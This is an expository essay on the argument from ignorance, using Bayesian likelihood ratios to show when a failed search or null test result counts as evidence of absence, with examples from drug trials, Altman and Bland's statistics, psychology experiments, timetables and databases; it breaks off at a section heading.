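# The argument from ignorance as inference from negative evidence

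## When a failure to find evidence counts against a claim

Someone who argues from ignorance treats the lack of evidence for a claim as a reason to think it false, or the lack of evidence against it as a reason to think it true. Logic textbooks list this as a fallacy, usually under its Latin name, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, but people rely on it daily, often with good results. A doctor who sees no fracture on the X-ray sends the patient home, and a programmer whose tests find no bug releases the program. The difficulty is telling the good uses from the bad ones.

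Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, set two examples side by side:

> Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't.

> This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects.

Both arguments move from "nobody has shown the opposite" to an unqualified conclusion. Most people find the one about ghosts weak and the one about the drug respectable, at least if somebody has tested the drug. So the form cannot be what makes the ghost argument bad. Hahn and colleagues think formal logic has failed with fallacies of this kind because changing only the subject can turn a bad argument into a decent one.

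The arguments differ in how likely contrary evidence was to come to light. If a drug has side effects, some patients will become ill, and if doctors are watching enough patients, a doctor will probably notice. But if ghosts don't exist, that alone wouldn't lead anyone to a proof that they don't, so we should expect to have no such proof whether ghosts exist or not.

### From Locke to Walton

John Locke popularized the term *argumentum ad ignorantiam* in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), but he used it for a different argument. Among the ways people win assent or silence an opponent, he included insisting that the other side either accept the proof on offer or produce a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry notes that Locke never called this a fallacy, and that he meant a comparative ignorance, in which the opponent may have evidence but none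 that is better. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, points out that Locke's definition does not mention a lack of evidence. On his reading, Locke was describing an unfair way to shift the burden of proof, similar to asking "Have you got a better plan?"

The modern meaning of "argument from ignorance" comes from textbooks, above all Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic* (1961). Copi and his later co-author Carl Cohen define the fallacy as claiming that a proposition is true simply because nobody has proved it false. They allow one exception, which Wreen (2003) examines in *Arguments from Ignorance and the Presumption of Ignorance*. In a criminal court, the defence may argue from the lack of proof of guilt to a verdict of not guilty. That exception rests on a legal rule about who has to prove what, and it does not make missing proof a sign of innocence. The philosopher Gerald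 Massey objected that many people who are acquitted did what they were accused of. Wreen defends Copi against this objection because Copi spoke only of verdicts, but he rejects Copi's general ban because he thinks a great many everyday arguments from ignorance are acceptable.

The philosopher Douglas Walton did most to say which ones. Walton, in *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996), defended the argument as often legitimate while condemning its use in episodes such as the Salem witch trials and the McCarthy hearings. His repair was to bring out a premise that speakers leave unspoken:

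- If A were true, people would know that A is true.
- People do not know that A is true.
- Therefore A is not true.

Adding the conditional premise makes the argument valid, so the remaining question is whether that premise is true. It is plausible in one of Walton's examples, where a thorough FBI investigation finds nothing on a suspect, but false if nobody has investigated.

Hinton accepts the idea but objects that the wording doesn't specify who would know or why they would. His own version has two premises, that we have no reliable evidence of p and that it is reasonable to expect we would have some if p were true. He also rejects one of Walton's favourite examples, in which one should treat a gun at a firing range as loaded if one does not know that it is unloaded. People there infer only that the gun might be loaded, and they act with care because a mistake could kill someone. The distinction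 matters for later cases because how likely a fault is and how careful one should be about it are separate questions.

The philosopher A. J. Kreider proposed doing without the hidden premise and arguing instead that the best explanation for the lack of any sign of a tiger in the room is that there is no tiger. Hinton replies, I think correctly, that this is the best explanation only because a tiger in the room would have left signs, so the argument still depends on the hidden premise.

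### What a null result does to the odds

Walton's conditional premise is either true or false, but real searches usually find what they are looking for only with some probability. An X-ray shows most fractures and misses some. A trial would probably have detected a common side effect but might well have missed a rare one. Handling such cases requires replacing Walton's "would" with a probability.

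In this section, the *fault* is whatever people are looking for, such as a toxic effect, a bug or a wrong answer, and F is the claim that the fault is there. A *null result*, N, is the outcome of a check or search that found nothing. The *sensitivity* of the check, s, is the probability that it finds the fault when there is one, so the *miss rate*, 1 − s, is the probability of a null result when there is a fault. The *false alarm rate*, a, is the probability that the check reports a fault when there is none. The *prior* is the probability of a fault before anyone knows the result of the check, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards.

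The mathematics needs only the definition of conditional probability: the probability of one thing given another is the probability of both together, divided by the probability of the other. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, has the example of a card player who glimpses that a card is red. The chance that it is the ace of hearts is now 1/52 divided by 1/2, or 1/26. Applied to a fault and a null result, the definition gives Bayes' theorem:

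P(F | N) = P(N | F) × P(F) / P(N)

The same equation holds for the claim that there is no fault:

P(not F | N) = P(N | not F) × P(not F) / P(N)

Divide the first equation by the second. The awkward term P(N) drops out, and since P(N | F) is 1 − s and P(N | not F) is 1 − a, what remains is

posterior odds of a fault = prior odds of a fault × (1 − s) / (1 − a)

where the odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite. The fraction (1 − s) / (1 − a) is the *likelihood ratio of a null result*. It is the number by which finding nothing multiplies the odds that there is something, and it contains everything that the check contributes.

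A truthful report that "we checked and found nothing" can lower the probability of a fault a lot or very little, depending on the check's sensitivity. Suppose the prior probability of a fault is 30% and the check's false alarm rate is 10%. The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the sensitivity is 0.8, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The posterior odds are then about 0.095, so the probability of a fault drops from 30% to about 9%. If the sensitivity is only 0.2, the ratio is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and the probability drops to about 28%.

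Of 1,000 items, 300 have the fault and 700 do not. Either check gives a null result for 630 of the good items. The check with a sensitivity of 0.8 also passes 60 faulty items, so 60 of the 690 items it passes are faulty. The check with a sensitivity of 0.2 passes 240 faulty items, so 240 of the 870 it passes are faulty.

When false alarms are rare, the denominator is close to 1 and the ratio nearly equals the miss rate, so the strength of a null result depends almost entirely on how often the check misses. Lowering the probability of the claim further requires a much more sensitive check. To bring the same 30% down to 1%, with the same false alarm rate, a check would need a sensitivity of about 98%.

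Walton's premise, "If A were true, people would know it", is the special case s = 1, which makes the ratio zero and rules the fault out completely. A check that could never find the fault and never raises a false alarm has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Most arguments from ignorance lie between these extremes. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) began the Bayesian analysis with roughly this claim in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, where they call the textbook examples "not unsound but simply weak". The ghost argument has a ratio near 1, and the ratio for the drug argument can be almost anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the trial.

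### Stephens's proof, and three ways for it to fail

Stephens argues from three assumptions that the common motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", taken as a statement about probability, is false in ordinary cases. He uses *absence of evidence* to mean that someone looked for a certain piece of evidence E and did not find it. *Evidence of absence* is an observation that lowers the probability of a claim H that something exists or has happened, for instance that a bear has visited a cabin.

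1. **Uncertainty.** The prior probability of H is less than 1. Somebody already certain of the bear has no reason to look for tracks.
2. **Genuine evidence.** E is more probable if H is true than if H is false. Bear tracks are likelier after a visit than without one.
3. **Total evidence.** The reasoner takes all of her background knowledge into account when she judges whether the second assumption holds.

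If tracks are more probable with a bear than without, then the absence of tracks is less probable with a bear than without. The overall probability of no tracks is an average of these two probabilities of absence, weighted by the probabilities that a bear did and did not come. The first assumption gives the no-bear case some weight, so the average is higher than the probability of no tracks given a bear. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior of H is its prior multiplied by P(no tracks | bear) / P(no tracks). That fraction is less than 1, so finding no tracks lowers the probability of a bear, provided the prior was above zero. In the notation used above, s > a makes the likelihood ratio less than 1.

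To see why the third assumption matters, suppose a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks. There will then be no tracks whether or not a bear came. Bears still leave tracks in snow, but for someone who knows about the friend, the sensitivity of looking out of the window has dropped to the false alarm rate, so she can infer nothing from the clean snow about whether a bear came. Someone who does not know about the friend will do the arithmetic correctly but with the wrong figure for s, and so will draw the usual conclusion from the same snow.

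The person who never looked is a simpler case. If I stay in bed with the curtains drawn, the probability that I see tracks is about zero whether or not there is a bear. The genuine evidence condition fails, so my not having seen tracks does not count against the bear at all. Tuzet (2015) warns against confusing the bare absence of evidence with the negative evidence that a test or inquiry provides, though he grants that the lack of evidence is sometimes probative too. Ordinary speech often blurs the two. "No-one has found any side effects" can describe a drug that has been carefully monitored for ten years or one that nobody has monitored. Stephens gives the unmonitored drug as a case where the motto is right.

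More rarely, the inference can also fail because the supposed evidence supports the opposite conclusion. If bears for some reason came mostly when there were no tracks, clean snow would suggest that a bear had come.

Stephens claims to have proved only the direction in which belief should move. His proof doesn't establish how far it should move, or that one should believe, all things considered, that the thing is absent. For example, if the prior probability of a fault is 80% instead of 30%, a null result from the better of the two checks above, with a sensitivity of 0.8, still leaves the probability at about 47%.

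### The motto at its strongest

Most people who repeat the motto understand this, and the best case for the motto comes from medical statistics. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling clinical trials "negative" when the difference between two treatments was not statistically significant. They wrote that such a trial has usually shown only an absence of evidence of a difference, because it was too small. They cite a review of 71 trials published in 1978 and 1979 without a significant result. Only 30% of the trials were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

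One example is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers reported a calculation that 1,800 patients were needed, but they enrolled 100. If the difference they considered worth detecting had existed, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result. The conventional threshold for significance also allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. A non-significant result was therefore 95% likely whether or not the difference existed, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.95, or 1. As a yes-or-no test of that difference, the trial provided essentially no evidence. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval (the range of differences compatible with the data) included differences in cure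 rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Errors of this kind have very probably cost lives. An overview of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase, found that they cut deaths by 22%. Only five of the trials had been significant individually, and Altman and Bland blame this for a long delay before doctors recognised the treatment's value. Counting the trials as nineteen failures against five successes was a mistake, because if the drugs had done nothing, a 5% threshold would have produced only about one significant trial in 24.

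A reader who learns only that a result was "not significant" can't tell how strongly it counts against an effect, because a significance threshold fixes the false alarm rate but not the sensitivity, and she needs both. Altman and Bland recommend asking first whether there are any data at all, then looking at the size of the effect and its confidence interval. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) applies this to a trial from which researchers had concluded that removing children's adenoids does not prevent further ear infections. The trial was designed to detect a 25% reduction in risk, and its confidence interval was compatible with a reduction of 18%. If the interval ended at 18%, the trial was evidence against the effect it was designed to detect, but only weak evidence against a somewhat smaller one that parents might still want.

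In public health, the motto is also a warning against doing nothing for lack of evidence. In August 1995, Altman and Bland were uncomfortable with statements of "no evidence" on questions such as whether people could catch BSE, or mad cow disease, from cattle. Seven months later the British government announced a probable link between BSE and a new fatal brain disease in humans.

This is consistent with Stephens. A likelihood ratio of 0.99 is below 1, so the null result is evidence of absence, but it is too weak to act on. The motto is wrong about whether such a result counts against the claim, though often nearly right about how much. I suspect much of the quarrel comes from the two sides answering different questions, one about whether there is evidence and the other about how strong it is.

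The astronomer Carl Sagan used the motto in 1996 against people who concluded that there is no intelligent life elsewhere because nobody has found any. As Stephens concedes, Sagan was attacking a deductive inference, and he was right that it does not follow that a claim is false just because nobody has proved it. But the failure of radio searches does make intelligent life less probable, by an amount that depends on how likely the searches were to pick up a signal if there was one. If that chance was 1% and false alarms are negligible, the failure multiplies the odds of intelligent life by 0.99.

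Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used the maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" at a press conference in Brussels on June 6, 2002, about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. He added that lacking evidence that something exists is different from having evidence that it doesn't. This is true, and it is the distinction between never having looked and having looked without success. Stephens interprets Rumsfeld as referring to the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons, and answers that the inspectors did search, so their failure was evidence that the weapons didn't exist. But the inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002, so by June their null result was three and a half years old. It was still evidence about 1998, but weaker evidence about 2002, because Iraq could have built weapons in the meantime, with only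 satellites and spies left to detect them. Stephens remarks in a footnote that absent evidence should carry a date, as in "no bear tracks within the past week".

### Why silence cannot be ominous

The motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" implies that a failed search makes a claim neither more nor less likely. Some people go further and treat the failed search as support for the claim. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. On February 21, 1942, Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, testified before a congressional hearing in San Francisco about Japanese-Americans, whom the government was about to intern. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage or espionage so far, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" because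 it convinced him that the sabotage was being timed, as Pearl Harbor had been.

If sabotage would have raised the probability that a secret organisation of saboteurs existed, then the absence of sabotage must lower it. This is because the probability of a claim before the evidence is in is an average of its probabilities with and without the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is, and an average lies between the values averaged. Warren could consistently treat the absence of sabotage as evidence for such an organisation only if he would have treated an outbreak of sabotage as evidence against it, which he presumably would not have done.

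Warren's reply was partly right, though, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that in early 1942 a reasonable person put the probability of an organised plot at 10%, thought that 30% of such plots would have struck by February, and gave a 2% chance to some sabotage happening without a plot. With no sabotage, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.98, and the probability of a plot falls from 10% to about 7.4%. The probability of a patient plot, one that would not yet have struck, rises slightly from 7% to the same 7.4%, because plots that would have struck by then are ruled out. Warren could reasonably say that if there was a plot, it was a patient one, but he also became more convinced that there was a plot, when the lack of sabotage made one less likely.

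Insisting that any real plotters were sure to wait would not have helped him either. On that assumption s is zero, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.98, and the quiet in February raises the probability of a plot only from 10% to 10.2%. If plotters are certain to stay quiet, quiet is only very weak evidence of a plot, because it is almost as likely without one.

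## A drug test that found no toxic effect

Drug testing is a convenient place to study the argument from ignorance, because a laboratory can measure how often its test misses a toxic drug and how often it raises a false alarm. Oaksford and Hahn used it to compare an argument from something found with an argument from nothing found:

> Drug A is toxic because a toxic effect was observed.

> Drug A is not toxic because no toxic effects were observed.

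Most people find the positive argument stronger than the negative one. Probability theory gives the same ranking for many real tests and the opposite ranking for others, so this preference need not be a prejudice against negative evidence.

### Comparing the two posteriors

In this example the fault F is that the drug is toxic, and h is the prior probability of F. The *specificity* of a test, 1 − a, is the probability of a null result when the drug is harmless. (Oaksford and Hahn call it selectivity.) The positive argument is as strong as the probability that the drug is toxic given that the test found an effect. The negative argument is as strong as the probability that the drug is not toxic given a null result. By Bayes' theorem these are

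P(F | effect found) = s × h / [s × h + a × (1 − h)]

P(not F | N) = (1 − a) × (1 − h) / [(1 − a) × (1 − h) + (1 − s) × h]

The extra term in each denominator is the chance of being misled, by a false alarm in the positive argument and by a miss in the negative one.

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 drugs, half of them toxic, with a strict test that has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. It flags 350 of the toxic drugs and 50 of the harmless ones, so a flagged drug is toxic with probability 350/400, or 0.875. It passes 450 harmless drugs and 150 toxic ones, so a drug that passes is harmless with probability 450/600, or 0.75. The positive argument is stronger here because the test misses toxic drugs more often than it flags harmless ones.

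Suppose instead that the laboratory's test often gives false alarms, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.7. It flags 475 toxic drugs and 150 harmless ones, and passes 350 harmless drugs and 25 toxic ones. The positive argument, that a flagged drug is toxic, is now right with probability 475/625, or 0.76. The negative argument, that a passed drug is harmless, is right with probability 350/375, or about 0.93. With this test, a negative result is better grounds for calling a drug safe than a positive result is for calling one toxic.

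Turning both posteriors into odds gives the general rule. After an effect, the odds that the drug is toxic are s × h / [a × (1 − h)]. After a null result, the odds that it is harmless are (1 − a) × (1 − h) / [(1 − s) × h]. The positive argument is stronger when its odds are higher, and multiplying out the fractions gives

s(1 − s) × h² > a(1 − a) × (1 − h)²

which is the condition that Hahn and colleagues state, in slightly different notation. With a prior of 0.5 the squared terms cancel, leaving s(1 − s) > a(1 − a). A product of this kind is largest at one half and shrinks towards 0 and 1, so the positive argument wins if the sensitivity is closer to one half than the specificity is. For a test whose sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, this means that the specificity has to be the higher of the two. The requirement on the sum is a mild one. It is the same as s > a, Stephens's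 condition that the evidence be genuine.

Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, repeat the 2004 paper's claim that a wide variety of clinical and psychological tests have sensitivities and specificities that favour the positive argument. If that is right, the ordinary preference for positive evidence is usually sound. But which argument is stronger depends partly on what the tester counts as a toxic effect. A laboratory that counts only organ damage will have few false alarms and many misses. If it also counts every small change in a blood value, it will catch more toxic drugs but flag more harmless ones. This change can make the negative argument the stronger one, even with the same drugs and instruments.

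### Strength and prior

An even prior is unrealistic for most drugs that reach a large trial. If only 10% of the drugs are toxic, the strict test gives 0.44 for the positive argument and 0.96 for the negative argument, so the order reverses again, although the test is the same. With the strict test, the positive argument is stronger only if the prior probability of toxicity is above about 40%.

Most of the 0.96 comes from the prior rather than the null result, since a drug picked at random was already harmless with probability 0.9. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, treats the strength of an argument as how much it should change a belief, and notes that comparing arguments for different claims takes a measure that leaves out the prior. The comparison here needs such a measure because "the drug is toxic" and "the drug is not toxic" are different claims.

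The likelihood ratio can measure an argument's strength without depending on the prior. With the strict test, finding an effect multiplies the odds of toxicity by 0.7/0.1, or 7, while finding nothing multiplies the odds of harmlessness by 0.9/0.3, or 3. With the jumpy test, these factors are about 3.2 and 14. Ranking the arguments by this ratio always gives the same order as ranking them by their posteriors at a prior of 0.5, so an even prior is fair for comparing them even though few drugs have one.

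Someone deciding whether to take the drug still needs the posterior, which depends on the prior. Clinicians call the posterior after a null result the test's negative predictive power, and specialists can overlook it. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* (Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues, 2022) reports this error with tests meant to reveal whether a patient is exaggerating or inventing symptoms.

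### One test against fifty

Oaksford and Hahn also tested in an experiment whether people judge such arguments as the theory recommends. Participants read invented dialogues on two topics, in which one character gives another a reason to believe something. The dialogues varied in whether the argument was positive or negative, whether it rested on one study or fifty, and whether the listener initially believed the conclusion weakly or strongly. The characters stated their beliefs in lines such as "I weakly believe that this drug has no side effects".

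All three variations had the effects that the Bayesian account predicts. Participants found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones and fifty studies more convincing than one. They also thought a character who already leaned towards the conclusion should end up more convinced of it than one who did not.

The argument has the same form whether it rests on one study or fifty, so participants cannot have been judging by form alone. It is harder to say how much the other forty-nine studies *should* strengthen the argument, since they may all miss the same effect.

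Hahn and colleagues acknowledged a year later that the experiment was a small basis for a general theory. It covered only two topics. They wrote that a jump from one study to fifty "seems impossible to ignore", so noticing it hardly shows that people notice subtler differences in the quality of evidence. They also worried that nobody talks like the character with the weak belief, and that the odd wording might have drawn attention.

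*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of ways a sentence can be biased, cites the result for the claim that missing evidence persuades people, especially after many attempts to find it and when they already held a strong belief. The closest thing to a replication of the result came from the original researchers.

### The Cardiff dialogues

In the first experiment of their 2005 paper, Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to judge dialogues on four topics: privatising public transport, the dangers of cloning, international environmental law, and whether children learn language mainly by nature or nurture. In the transport dialogue, Adam says he is "fairly convinced" that privatisation is beneficial. Brenda tells him he can be certain, because she has read an interview in which members of a non-governmental research body said it was beneficial,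 citing better service and lower costs. Participants rated how convinced Adam should now be on a scale from 0 ("not convinced at all") to 10 ("totally convinced").

Each dialogue had a positive and a negative version, and in half of the versions Adam only "sort of" believed the claim. The researchers varied the reliability of the source instead of the number of studies. In some versions, for example, Brenda got the claim from passers-by in a television street interview. Every participant rated all 32 dialogues, one for each combination, in about 15 minutes.

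| What varied | Higher mean | Lower mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of argument | 4.53 (positive) | 4.27 (negative) | 0.26 |
| Source | 5.58 (more reliable) | 3.21 (less reliable) | 2.37 |
| Adam's prior belief | 4.47 (stronger) | 4.32 (weaker) | 0.15 |

All three differences are statistically significant and go in the predicted direction, so the 2004 pattern held with different topics, wording and evidence. The paper was about negative evidence, but the difference between positive and negative arguments is only a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The difference between sources is about nine times as large, and about sixteen times as large as the difference made by Adam's prior belief. The experiment is good evidence that people care where a claim comes from.

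A Bayesian should expect the source to have a large effect. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Informal Argumentation* (Karaslaan, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2018) sets out the usual model, in which an unreliable source is equally likely to offer an argument whether the conclusion is true or false. Suppose that a reliable source would make Brenda's argument with probability 0.9 if privatisation were beneficial and 0.1 if it were not. If Adam is 80% sure that the source is reliable, the likelihood ratio is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 4.6. If he is only 20% sure, it is about 1.4. If he starts with a probability of 0.6 that privatisation is beneficial, he should end with 0.87 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

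It is less clear whether the negative dialogues contained the kind of negative evidence a drug test produces. Hahn and colleagues print only the positive version of the transport dialogue and describe the negative one as arguing that privatisation is not beneficial. If the research body in that version simply reported that privatisation does no good, then Adam heard a negative conclusion, not a report that researchers had looked for benefits and found none. The gap of 0.26 would then measure how people respond to a negative conclusion rather than to a null result.

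### What a rating can prove

A rating of 4.5 out of 10 cannot be read as a probability of 0.45. Adam already believes the claim, at least "sort of", before he hears an argument for it. The argument should make him more convinced, and so put his probability above one half, unless he takes a poor argument as a sign that no better one exists. Yet the average rating is below 5 for both levels of prior belief. Participants may have used 0 to mean "undecided" instead of "certain that it is false", in which case a rating of 4.47 corresponds to a probability of about 0.72, which is quite sensible. Or they may have ignored Adam's opinion and graded Brenda's argument, which would also explain why his prior belief made so little difference.

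Without knowing how participants used the scale, nobody can say whether a gap of 0.26 is the right size. The theory predicts the size of the gap only for someone who assumes a particular sensitivity and specificity, and the dialogues gave neither.

The directions of the three effects are also easy to predict without Bayes. A reader who gave an argument some points for a respectable source, a point for being positive and a fraction of a point if Adam already agreed would produce ratings that show all three effects. She would differ from a Bayesian because she would add the same points for the same evidence whatever Adam already believed. For a Bayesian, the same evidence should change a belief a lot if it starts near the middle of the scale and only slightly if it is already near certainty. Hahn and colleagues note that their account predicts many such interactions between prior belief, evidence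 and type of argument, but they leave these for more detailed modelling.

The jumpy test would make an even clearer comparison. Someone who always trusts a finding over a null result reaches the Bayesian conclusion about the strict test but not about the jumpy one. As Hahn and colleagues describe them, neither the 2004 nor the 2005 experiment varied sensitivity against specificity, so neither could identify such a person.

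In 2005 Hahn and colleagues used participants' judgements to check their own intuitions about which arguments are strong, since researchers easily mistake their own intuitions for everybody's. But in her 2020 review Hahn insists that such judgements cannot justify the Bayesian standard itself, because finding litter on a street does not show that people ought to drop it. If most people found the ghost argument convincing, it would still have a likelihood ratio near 1. The case for Bayes' theorem must rest on something else, such as the proof that a person whose beliefs violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money.

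### Tests with numbers in them

In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) fitted a Bayesian model to the ratings from the Cardiff dialogues. *Rational argument, rational inference*, a later review of this research, presents the fit only as showing that the responses are compatible with Bayesian predictions. In such a fit, researchers choose the probabilities that bring the model closest to the data. This shows that some set of beliefs would make the ratings rational, but not whether the participants held those beliefs.

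Karaslaan and colleagues fitted a model of the same family to ratings by Turkish and English participants. Turkish grammar requires speakers to mark whether they saw an event or only heard about it, while in English this is optional. The two groups responded differently to that distinction and to the informant's reliability, and the model fitted both groups well with different parameters for each. The researchers conclude that both cultures may combine evidence by the same rule but start from different assumptions. That is plausible, but the model can fit a cultural difference by changing its parameters, so its good fit is only weak evidence for a shared rule.

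The stricter method is to fix the probabilities before looking at the ratings. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes an experiment by Harris, Hsu and Madsen, published in 2012, on arguments that something is bad because Hitler did it or liked it. Participants read five such dialogues, about transport policy, economic policy, a religion, a smoking ban in parks and a film, and rated how convinced the listener should be. Afterwards they estimated what proportion of bad policies, and what proportion of good ones, Hitler had been responsible for. Dividing the first proportion by the second gives a likelihood ratio, so the researchers could predict each topic's rating without adjusting any parameters to fit. The predictions accounted for 92% of the variation between topics. This is a much better test than a fitted curve, but the 92% is for group averages on only five topics, and individual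 participants may have been much less consistent.

The same review reports a test in which the researchers set the probabilities themselves. Harris and Hahn (2009) showed participants a map of a city divided into 100 squares, on which two or three fallible witnesses had marked where a body might be. Participants first saw a case in which the witnesses agreed completely and learned how confident this made the police, which indirectly told them how reliable the witnesses were. They then judged cases in which the witnesses partly disagreed. The Bayesian model predicted 91% of the variation in their answers, and a model in which people average the reports did much worse. So people can come close to Bayesian answers when they are given the numbers, at least for positive reports.

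People may find it harder to reason from what is absent than from what is present. *Missing the dog that failed to bark* (2013) reports three studies in which people weighed hypotheses using both present and absent features. They relied too heavily on the present features, and those who did so most consistently were also the most confident. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect. It would produce higher ratings for positive arguments in any experiment, however sensitive the test, so the small gap in the Cardiff ratings could come from good Bayesian reasoning, a bias against absences, or both. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence: Rational Inferences From Absent Data* gives a more favorable account of how people reason. Its two experiments varied how strongly people should have expected an absence, on the principle that an absence deserves more attention the less likely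 it was.

To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would have to tell people how often the test misses and how often it raises false alarms, then ask them about both results. Hahn and colleagues gave their participants no such figures. Harris, Hsu and Madsen supplied frequencies in one experiment, but it tested arguments about Hitler. The closest match is in research on how people test hypotheses, where experimenters have told participants what percentage of each group has a certain feature and asked how much a "yes" or a "no" should change their minds. Participants underestimated how much the two answers differed in informativeness, especially when "no" was the more informative answer, as it is with the jumpy test. They did better when each percentage appeared beside its complement. For a drug test, this would mean showing a 95% chance of detection beside a 5% chance of a miss.

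## Timetables, catalogues and ghosts: how complete is the record?

Suppose someone wants to know whether the 13:00 train from London King's Cross to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. She looks at the timetable, sees that Hatfield isn't listed, and concludes that the train doesn't stop there. Almost everyone would accept this argument, which Hahn and colleagues take from Walton. The passenger has no measurement of the timetable's sensitivity, but she knows that its compilers try to include every stop, so if the train stopped at Hatfield, the timetable would almost certainly list it.

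A record is *epistemically closed* if it is complete, so that a reader can take whatever is missing from it to be false. The term comes from the linguist Benoît de Cornulier. (Many philosophers use it for a different principle, about whether people know what follows from the things they know.)

### Closed worlds

Most databases depend on the assumption that their records are complete. An airline stores only the flights it operates. When a customer looks for a direct flight from Cardiff to Lima, the program searches the stored flights, finds none and displays "no flights". In 1978 the computer scientist Keith Clark described this rule as *negation as failure*, meaning that a program treats a claim as false if every attempt to prove it from the stored facts and rules fails. The rule is safe under what fellow computer scientist Raymond Reiter called the *closed-world assumption*, that any claim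 of the relevant kind that does not follow from the database is false.

This differs from ordinary deduction, where a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows if you add more. Here a clerk can enter one new flight and change the answer from "no" to "yes".

Oaksford and Hahn wrote in 2004 that the assumption is rarely justified outside a computer. Hinton disagrees, citing the attendance list his students sign and the team line-ups on television before a match. He also denies that drawing a conclusion from a complete list is an argument from ignorance, because someone who reads the full list of World Cup winners and doesn't find Poland is not ignorant of anything relevant. This second disagreement is mostly about the name, since a complete list is the case where the sensitivity is 1.

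Incomplete lists are the harder cases, and Hinton distinguishes three kinds. We may know that some data are missing, we may only suspect it, or the data may have no limit, as with a drug that future patients will take. He thinks that if the list of World Cup winners had a blank beside even one year, we would probably not accept that Poland has never won.

That seems too strict. Suppose the list covers twenty tournaments and one year is blank. Somebody who knows nothing about football thinks there is a 20% chance that Poland has won exactly once, with each year equally likely, and no chance that it has won more than once. If Poland had won, the list would show it with probability 19/20, so the miss rate is 0.05. Not finding Poland on the list lowers the 20% to about 1.2%, even with the blank year. The argument becomes weak only if much more is missing, or if whoever made the list had a reason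 to leave out Poland's year in particular. In one of Walton's own examples, so many of Aristotle's works are lost that we can't conclude he never discussed a subject just because the surviving ones don't.

### Yes, no and nothing

The timetable either lists a station or doesn't. In many other records, a search can have three outcomes: an entry that affirms the claim, an entry that denies it, or nothing on the subject. Hahn and Oaksford built this into their Bayesian account so that closure could be a matter of degree. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, a paper about reference letters, give the formula. If h is the claim and n means that the search found nothing, then

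P(not h | n) = P(n | not h) × P(not h) / P(n)

where P(n | not h) is whatever probability remains after subtracting the chances of an affirming and a denying entry from 1. In odds, finding nothing multiplies the odds of h by P(n | h) / P(n | not h).

Take a historian who searches newspaper archives for a secret treaty between two countries, with these invented probabilities:

| What the archive contains | If there was a treaty | If there was none |
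|---|---|---|
| A report that it exists | 20% | 2% |
| A report that it does not exist | 5% | 8% |
| Nothing | 75% | 90% |

If she finds nothing, the odds of a treaty are multiplied by 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83, so a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.45. We should expect a change this small, because governments keep secret treaties out of the newspapers. If reporters had exposed 90% of such treaties and only 8% had left no trace in the press, the same empty search would lower the probability from 0.5 to about 0.08.

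The three outcomes also help with arguments like the one about ghosts, which infer a positive claim from the lack of a denial. Hahn and colleagues give the example of an office picnic. You ask the organiser whether your colleague Smith is coming, and she replies, "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming." If nobody has answered the invitation yet, her reply gives you no reason to expect him. If everybody has answered, he must have said yes. If only some people have answered, your confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

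To put figures on this, suppose that a share r of the people invited have replied, all truthfully, and that Smith was as likely to come as not. If he is coming, he certainly hasn't said that he isn't. If he isn't coming, the chance that he hasn't said so is 1 − r. Bayes' theorem gives

P(Smith is coming) = 0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − r)] = 1 / (2 − r)

which is 0.5 when nobody has replied, 0.67 when half have, 0.91 when 90% have and 1 when everyone has.

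The formula assumes that people who are coming and people who aren't reply equally often. It needs only the reply rate of those who aren't coming, which may be lower because people often put off sending a refusal. If 80% of the office has replied, the formula gives 0.83. But if that 80% includes everyone who is coming and only 60% of those who aren't, the right answer is 0.71. The overall reply rate is therefore not enough to establish how closed the organiser's inbox is for this purpose.

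The organiser's answer is also odd, because she would surely have told you if Smith had accepted. Harris and colleagues explain reference letters using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be as informative as the occasion requires. By that maxim, the organiser's roundabout answer suggests that Smith hasn't replied. If people who are coming and people who aren't reply equally often, his silence leaves the probability that he is coming at 0.5, even if nine colleagues in ten have replied. But if the invitation had asked only for refusals, people who are coming would stay silent, and Smith's silence would raise the probability to 1/(2 − r), where r is now the share of refusers who write in.

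### Four records in an experiment

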